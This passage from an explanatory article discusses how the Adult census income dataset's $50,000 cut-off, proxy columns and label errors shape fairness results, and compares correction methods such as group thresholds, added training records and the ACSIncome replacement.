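Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 76th percentile of US income in 1994, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, with a median income of $26,000. These percentiles match the shares of high earners in Adult, so they appear to describe only the people who pass the filter. The logistic regression mentioned earlier was 85% accurate overall but 92.7% accurate on women and 91.4% on Black people, because nearly 90% of each group falls below the $50,000 cut-off.

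#### The sweep of cut-offs

Ding and colleagues then raised the cut-off in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new gradient boosting model at each step. For each model they measured accuracy, the difference between the groups' predicted high-income rates (demographic parity), and the difference between the shares of each group's actual high earners that were correctly classified (equal opportunity). Accuracy and both differences varied substantially with the cut-off.

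Ding and colleagues also applied three methods for making predictions more equal between groups. These methods reduced accuracy significantly more with an income cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. At the highest cut-offs, so few high earners remained that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity were too wide for useful comparisons. They conclude that the $50,000 cut-off often understates the problems a fairness method would face at other cut-offs.

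The sweep did not compare predicted rates with observed rates, so it gives no shortfall figures. It also may not have compared women with men, since the description does not name the groups and the paper's tables compare white people with Black people. The models had only five trees, the same number as Cunningham and Delany's model with the larger shortfall, so any shortfalls would be those of a heavily restricted classifier.

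The formula that Leino and colleagues derived for an idealised best classifier gives a rough idea of how the shortfall would change with the observed rate. In the table below, the distance D between high and low earners stays at 2 and only the observed rate changes.

| Observed rate | Predicted rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 55% |
| 10.9% (women at $50,000) | 7.0% | 35% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 20% |
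| 30.4% (men at $50,000) | 27.4% | 10% |
| 40% | 38.4% | 4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | none |
| 60% | 61.6% | none (3% too many) |

Lowering the income cut-off raises both sexes' observed rates and shrinks both the shortfalls in predicted rates and the gap between women's and men's shortfalls. Once more than half of a group is above the cut-off, the classifier predicts too many high earners in that group. Raising the cut-off above $50,000 has the opposite effect, and women's shortfall grows more than men's because women's observed rate is already in the part of the table where the shortfall changes fastest.

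A real sweep of the cut-offs would not follow these numbers exactly, because moving the cut-off also changes how well the columns separate the two classes. Working part-time, for example, helps distinguish people above and below $15,000 but may be useless at $70,000. IPUMS Adult has the incomes needed to measure the shortfall directly at each cut-off.

### Columns that stand in for sex

Deleting the sex column barely changed the accuracy or disparate impact of Besse and colleagues' models. They were testing the advice that an algorithm should not use a sensitive attribute, which they attribute to European data protection rules. The models could not have used the labels Husband and Wife, because Besse and colleagues had already dropped the relationship column as redundant.

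Besse and colleagues also tried a test that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination, which compares the decisions on two people who are identical except for their sex. For a classifier, this means changing the sex in a person's record and checking whether the label changes. The test detected no discrimination on Adult. They then built a classifier that computes the label each person would get as a woman and as a man, and gives the more favourable one. This classifier always passes the test, but its disparate impact was nearly the same as before.

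Their explanation is that other columns act as proxies for sex. Marital status is the clearest case. The training file lists 14,976 people as married and living with a civilian spouse, and 13,319 of them (89%) are men. In the general population, being married reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, since nearly every married couple in 1994 consisted of a man and a woman. Marital status is a strong proxy for sex in Adult because the dataset includes so few wives.

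It is also a strong predictor of income. About 45% of the people living with a spouse are high earners, compared with 7% of everyone else. A classifier therefore gives marriage a large weight, and men collect it more often. In the worked example earlier, the invented weight for being married was 1.4. About 61% of the men and 15% of the women in the training file live with a civilian spouse, so this one column would raise the average man's sum above the average woman's by

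1.4 × (0.61 − 0.15) ≈ 0.64

Adding 0.64 to the sum multiplies the odds of a high income by e^0.64, or about 1.9, although the classifier never sees anyone's sex.

Working hours carry similar information. Le Quy and colleagues find that men outnumber women by about seven to one among people who work more than 40 hours a week, compared with two to one in the whole dataset. They also report that men outnumber women by at least five to one among highly educated people with high incomes, but this adds little evidence about education because the ratio among all high earners in Adult is 5.6 to one.

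These columns can affect the predicted rates for women and men even if the classifier never infers anyone's sex. Longer hours predict higher income for both, and men work longer hours more often. So identifying a column as a proxy for sex does not settle whether a classifier should use it. Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every column correlated with a sensitive attribute could drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. On Adult, removing marital status and hours would also bring the scores of high and low earners closer together. By the threshold explanation, this would probably make the shortfall larger.

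Disparate impact does not measure the size of either sex's shortfall. However, the logistic regressions and random forests of Cooper and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues were also trained without the sex column, and their shortfall was still larger for women. Women's larger shortfall therefore does not depend on the classifier having sex as an input.

### ACSIncome, the proposed replacement

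Ding and colleagues built new datasets to reduce the field's reliance on Adult. The closest replacement is ACSIncome, which applies the same prediction task to people in the American Community Survey, a much larger Census Bureau survey that US residents must answer by law. The 2018 national version has 1,664,500 rows and 10 features. Its filter resembles Becker's and keeps people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income above $100.

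ACSIncome differs from Adult, however, in using each person's own total income for both the filter and the label, so a working wife's inclusion and label do not depend on her husband's income. Its relationship column also has a single "husband/wife" value, so it does not reveal a married person's sex as Adult's does.

A classifier that labels everyone in the national data a low earner is 63.1% accurate, so 36.9% of people have incomes above $50,000. Inflation explains much of the increase from Adult's 23.9%, since $50,000 in the early 1990s was worth roughly $85,000 in 2018. Fairlearn lists ACSIncome's size, more recent data and adjustable cut-off as improvements over Adult.

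The overall shortfall should be smaller on ACSIncome than on Adult because more of the people in it are above the cut-off. Leino and colleagues' formula can estimate the shortfall if D is chosen to match the accuracy of real models. Ding and colleagues' gradient boosting models were 86.4% accurate on IPUMS Adult and between 80% and 82% accurate on ACSIncome, which correspond to D values of about 1.9 and 1.7. With these values, the formula gives an overall shortfall of about 18% on Adult and 9% on ACSIncome. These are estimates from an idealised model, but 18% is close to the overall shortfall of Cooper and colleagues' logistic regressions on Adult.

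#### Results by race and by state

Ding and colleagues report no predicted rates by sex on ACSIncome. Their comparison between the two datasets concerns race.

| Dataset | White high earners missed | Black high earners missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPUMS Adult, 1994 | 42.0% | 53.5% | 11.5 points |
| ACSIncome, 2018 | 33.5% | 48.3% | 14.8 points |

The newer models miss fewer high earners in both groups, which fits the prediction of a smaller shortfall. The gap between the groups grew, although the newer dataset has more than 30 times as many rows. Ding and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor the passage of time necessarily reduces such gaps. Checking whether the same holds for women and men would require counting false positives and false negatives for each sex.

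Any shortfall on ACSIncome would also depend on which states and years a researcher used. The data covers each state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. Ding and colleagues found that training a model on one state and testing it on another had unpredictable effects on accuracy and on the gap between groups. A model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate in later years, but the gap stayed almost constant. A shortfall measured in one year may therefore be a better guide to the next year than a shortfall measured in one state is to the whole country.

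Preprocessing adds another source of variation. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper about documenting preprocessing choices, uses the California data to compare the shares of men and women above the cut-off, and the fairness of the resulting classifiers, under different settings. A study that reports a shortfall on ACSIncome should therefore name the state, year, filter and cut-off along with the model.

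### Accurate labels and fair pay

How well a classifier matches the labels doesn't show whether the women in the dataset were paid fairly. The labels reflect differences in hours, occupation and promotion as well as any discrimination by employers, and Adult has no column that separates these causes. A classifier that reproduced both observed rates perfectly would also reproduce any effects of discrimination. One that predicted more high-earning women than the labels contain might satisfy some idea of fairness, but it would misdescribe incomes in the survey.

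Ding and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own datasets, using census data to test algorithms and leaving the study of inequality itself to social scientists. Besse and colleagues treat the labels as stand-ins for a bank's lending decisions. The distinction matters more there, because a bank that copied the observed rates would carry past differences in pay into its lending.

The labels also contain errors. The incomes are probably from 1993, since the March survey's income questions refer to the preceding year, according to the Census Bureau's 1999 documentation. When someone did not answer an income question, the Bureau used the answer of a respondent with similar characteristics, a method it had used in some form since 1962. Some people's labels are therefore based partly on another person's income. People also tend to under-report their income in household surveys, according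 to Fabris and colleagues.

The tax model also introduces errors. Feenberg compared the survey's simulated taxes with a sample of real tax returns and found them 20% to 35% too high in most years. In 1998 both income and tax were about half of what the returns showed. He considered the differences modest for survey data but was concerned about how much they varied from year to year.

Some reporting errors depend on sex. The Census Bureau (2018) compared couples' answers in the March survey with their tax filings. When a wife earned more than her husband, the husband's reported earnings were 2.9 percentage points higher than in the filings. An error of that size changes a label only near the $50,000 cut-off, such as when a husband who earned $49,000 reports about $50,400.

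Random errors make the columns less informative about the label, which tends to increase the shortfall. Errors that favour one sex also shift that sex's observed rate. Comparing predictions with labels cannot reveal the second kind, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

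## Correcting the shortfall and what it costs

A modeller can remove most of the shortfall with little loss of accuracy by lowering the decision threshold to a separate value for each sex. Meeting the four-fifths rule reduces accuracy much more, because the model must then predict high income for about twice as many women as have it in the dataset.

### Two targets

Matching each sex's predicted high-income rate to its observed rate gives both sexes an underestimation score of 1 but leaves disparate impact at 0.36, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. The table shows the results of each target for 1,000 women and 1,000 men with Adult's observed rates.

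| Target | Women labelled high earners | Men labelled high earners | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (typical uncorrected classifier) | 80 | 260 | 0.31 |
| Match each sex's observed rate | 109 | 304 | 0.36 |
| Four-fifths rule, men at their observed rate | 243 | 304 | 0.80 |
| Four-fifths rule, overall rate kept at 23.9% | 205 | 256 | 0.80 |

Of the 1,000 women, 109 are high earners, so a classifier that labels 243 of them as high earners must be wrong about at least 134. In the full dataset, even a program that could look up every recorded label would have to mislabel about 2,170 people, or 4.4% of the total, to bring the ratio of women's to men's predicted high-income rates to 0.8.

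Adding up women's logistic regression scores gives a nearly correct estimate of how many are high earners when the model includes a sex column. But a lender or employer who needs a yes or no for each person has to apply a threshold to the scores.

### One lower threshold for everyone

The simplest correction is a single threshold below 0.5. To choose it, the modeller scores rows that were not used in training and sorts them from highest to lowest score. If 2,390 of 10,000 such rows are high earners, the threshold goes between the 2,390th and 2,391st scores, so that the number of predicted high earners equals the actual number.

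The match holds only for the total, because extra men can make up for missing women. The formula that Leino and colleagues derived for an idealised best classifier shows the size of the effect. For a threshold t other than 0.5, it becomes

predicted rate = r × Φ(D/2 − h/D) + (1 − r) × Φ(−D/2 − h/D), where h = ln((1 − r)/r) + ln(t/(1 − t))

With D = 2 for both sexes, it gives these results.

| Threshold | Women labelled high, per 1,000 | Men labelled high, per 1,000 | Low earners among the women labelled high | Accuracy, everyone |
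|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 70 | 274 | 26% | 88.2% |
| 0.41 for everyone | 89 | 314 | 32% | 87.9% |
| 0.32 for women, 0.43 for men | 109 | 304 | 38% | 87.8% |
| 0.12 for women, 0.5 for men | 219 | 274 | 59% | 85.8% |

Using the same threshold of 0.41 for women and men makes the total number of predicted high earners match the observed total, but the model still predicts 19% too few high-income women and 3% too many high-income men. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.41 adds 40 men per 1,000 but only 19 women per 1,000, because fewer women have scores between those two values.

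Some models label too many women and too many men as high earners. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) gives counts for a LightGBM gradient boosting model on 3,257 held-back rows. The model labelled 14.4% of women and 44.5% of men as high earners, while the actual rates were 12.0% and 29.8%. That is 20% too many women and 50% too many men. A low threshold or extra weight on high earners in training would produce this pattern. The disparate impact of 0.65 published for this model compares the rates of low-income labels. Computed on high-income labels, as elsewhere in the fairness literature, it is 0.32.

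### A threshold for each sex

Separate thresholds for women and men can exactly match both observed rates on the rows used to choose the thresholds. In the idealised table, this lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and meeting the four-fifths rule lowers it by 2.4 points.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that separate thresholds for each group are the most accurate way to reach a required disparate impact ratio, provided the scores are the true probabilities. Their procedure starts from the labels at a threshold of 0.5 and changes them one at a time, starting with the changes that lose the least accuracy for the amount of the gap they close. Moving a woman with score p from low to high income loses 1 − 2p correct labels on average, and moving a man from high to low loses 2p − 1. With a target ratio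 of 0.8, the gap is 0.8 times the men's high-income rate minus the women's rate. Changing one woman's label in Adult closes about 2.5 times as much of this gap as changing one man's, because there are half as many women and the men's rate is multiplied by 0.8. The procedure would therefore relabel a woman with a score of 0.40 before a man with a score of 0.55, although her change loses twice as much accuracy.

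Lipton and colleagues applied separate thresholds for women and men to the 32,561 rows of Adult's training file, with half held back for testing. The uncorrected model labelled 8% of women and 25% of men as high earners, a disparate impact of 0.31. The separate thresholds raised it to 0.53 and left accuracy at 0.85. The disparate impact in the labels is 0.36, so the corrected model must overpredict high incomes for women, underpredict them for men, or both. If the men's rate stayed at 25%, the women's would be about 13%, compared with an observed 10.9%.

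To meet the four-fifths rule, Besse and colleagues kept the men's threshold at 0.5 and lowered the women's on the training rows until disparate impact was close to 0.8. This worked for logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting. They call the loss of accuracy reasonable, but they plot it without giving a number.

They write that more than half of the predictions that "should have been false" among women came out true. This makes sense if it means that more than half of the women labelled high earners were low earners, and the idealised table gives 59%. Taken literally, it means that the models labelled over half of all low-earning women as high earners, which is impossible at a disparate impact of 0.8. If the men's predicted rate is about 26%, the women's is about 21%. Even if every woman labelled a high earner were a low earner, they would make up less than a quarter of low-earning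 women.

This is hard to see in average accuracy because women are only a third of the rows. Besse and colleagues warn that false positives may be very harmful to the decision maker. In bank lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who may not repay it.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's tool for setting group thresholds on eight prediction tasks. The income task used newer census data instead of Adult and grouped people by race. The tool reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the groups were nearly equal. The five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data. The tool also chooses between thresholds at random, so two people in the same group with the same score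 can get different labels. Labels also changed between identical runs until Narla fixed the random seed.

### Separate models for women and men

Besse and colleagues also trained separate models on the women and the men. For all three model types, disparate impact rose only slightly towards the level in the labels, while accuracy stayed fairly stable.

The gain from separate models was larger for logistic regression and the decision tree than for gradient boosting. A single logistic regression gives marriage or a degree the same weight for both sexes, and separate models remove that restriction. Gradient boosting can already learn that a column relates to income differently for women and men.

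Splitting the model leaves the 0.5 threshold in place, which may be why separate models helped so little.

### Adding training records

In the paper that tested their ideas on artificial university applicants, Blanzeisky and Cunningham also tried to repair the training data. A modeller who uses their methods adds artificial high-earning women and then trains as usual. They compared three sources for the new records:

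- **Relabelled low earners.** Copy a low-earning woman and change the label to high income.
- **Relabelled men.** Copy a high-earning man and change the sex to female.
- **SMOTE.** Pick two similar high-earning people and create a record between them. Halfway between a 40-year-old who works 50 hours and a 46-year-old who works 44 is a 43-year-old who works 47. Blanzeisky and Cunningham keep only the new records that belong to the disadvantaged group.

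The score depends heavily on how many records are added. When Blanzeisky and Cunningham doubled the number of successful applicants in the disadvantaged group, the scores for the relabelled men varied with how unbalanced the data was and ranged from 0.21 to 3.3. They then chose the number by cross-validation, trying 5% to 100% of the available records in steps of 5%. On one artificial dataset, both kinds of relabelled record brought the score close to 1, while SMOTE had little effect.

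With a neural network on Adult, all three methods reduced the underprediction for women. Using relabelled men overshot by about 10%, so the model would label about 12% of women as high earners instead of the observed 10.9%. It also raised balanced accuracy. Blanzeisky and Cunningham suspect that trying more values for the number of records would shrink the overshoot.

Adult's training file has 6,662 high-earning men, so each step of 5% adds about 333 records, equal to 28% of the 1,179 real high-earning women. Neighbouring settings can therefore give quite different predicted rates.

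On Adult, adding relabelled records is mostly an indirect way of lowering the women's threshold. For a flexible classifier that uses sex as an input, the odds of a high income for women with the same record are the number of high earners among them divided by the number of low earners. If high-earning men had the same records as high-earning women, adding 1,179 of these men relabelled as women would double the odds, which would change the predicted labels in the same way as lowering the women's threshold to 0.33. Adding 1,179 low earners relabelled as high earners would add only 1,179 / 9,592 ≈ 0.12 to the odds, equivalent to a threshold of 0.47.

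The men's and women's records don't fully resemble each other. Husbands make up a larger share of Adult's high-earning men than wives do of its high-earning women. If the relationship column is kept, the copies of husbands' records show women recorded as Husband, a combination that almost never occurs in real rows, so the network may learn less from them about real women.

### Changing the training objective

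A modeller can also train for the target directly. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) did this with logistic regression in *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*. Their program changes one weight at random and keeps the change if it improves balanced accuracy and brings the women's score closer to 1. It sometimes keeps a worse set of weights to avoid getting stuck. On a version of Adult without most of its category columns, the women's score came close to 1 with little loss of balanced accuracy. The objective leaves out the men's score, so the men's predicted rate could be too high or too low.

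Adjusting existing settings helped less. Underprediction improved by just 2% when Blanzeisky and Cunningham considered it only in choosing settings such as regularization strength.

O'Neill and Costello suggest removing columns so that more training rows share each combination of features. They did not test this, and they expect it to reduce accuracy. If the threshold is the main cause of the shortfall, removing columns would also increase the shortfall.

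Other methods limit the difference between the sexes during training. Few studies give predicted rates for women and men before and after such a correction, but two allow a comparison. Lipton and colleagues report the rates in a table, though the columns for the two observed rates are swapped. Risser and colleagues report error rates for several corrected models, including two they abbreviate as ZFN and ZFA. The predicted rates can be calculated from these error rates.

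| Model | Women: predicted (observed) | Men: predicted (observed) | Disparate impact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues, uncorrected | 8% (11%) | 25% (31%) | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Lipton and colleagues, limit during training | 7% (11%) | 24% (31%) | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Risser and colleagues, ZFN | 11% (11%) | 20% (31%) | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Risser and colleagues, ZFA | 47% (11%) | 52% (31%) | 0.89 | 0.66 |

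The disparate impacts for Risser and colleagues' models are calculated from the error rates. Risser and colleagues report higher values, 0.64 and 0.95, which is the mismatch described earlier.

The limit that Lipton and colleagues tested slightly worsened the shortfall for both sexes. ZFN matched women's observed high-income rate, but it improved disparate impact mainly by cutting men's rate by a third. ZFA came close to equal rates for women and men by labelling about half of all people high earners.

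Such swings are common. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, found that one correction method labelled 0.5% of people in Adult as high earners and another labelled 39.3%, while the true share is 23.9%. Comparing the accuracy of methods that select such different numbers of people is nearly meaningless. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that offers a partial safeguard by letting users require that a correction only raises a group's rate.

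Group thresholds also compare well with more elaborate methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared methods on newer census tasks, using more than 10,000 training and evaluation runs. Group thresholds on an ordinary model's scores could match the accuracy of any other method at the same difference in error rates. The study measured error rates and did not use Adult, so the result does not directly cover predicted rates for women and men.

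### Using sex at prediction time

To apply separate thresholds, the classifier's user must know each person's sex and let it change the decision. Many correction methods avoid this by using sex only in training. Lipton and colleagues argue that this often makes things worse, because the model must then infer sex from other columns.

In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring depended only on work experience. The men had more experience, and the women had longer hair. A method that used sex only in training nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some less experienced men with long hair. On Adult, such a method could use marital status and working hours in the same way.

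Using a separate threshold for each sex preserves the ranking within each sex, so a woman is never passed over for a woman with a lower score. Goethals and colleagues prove that changing this ranking makes sense only if the data is biased within a sex as well as between the sexes, for example if it understates some women's incomes more than others'. Lipton and colleagues add that thresholds can let every woman who already had a favourable label keep it, and that policymakers can understand thresholds more easily than the settings of a training method.

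Barach's method for correcting decisions on Adult re-scores each person with sex, race and age group set to the values of the higher-earning group, and flags anyone whose label changes. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the disparate impact ratio substantially but left it below 0.8, because education, hours and employer type are still correlated with the protected attributes.

The main objection is legal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions that discriminate on protected characteristics, and Lipton and colleagues note that disparate treatment under that law includes decisions explicitly based on those characteristics. They say it is debated whether every formal use of sex in a model counts as disparate treatment. A model that reconstructs sex from other columns may be just as suspect as one that uses it directly. Besse and colleagues say that a court could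 judge the lower threshold for women unfair, and that it raises political questions beyond statistics.

Narla points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs discrimination in US lending, does not adopt the four-fifths rule. A bank that lowered women's threshold to reach 0.8 would accept the additional false positives to meet a guideline written for employment.
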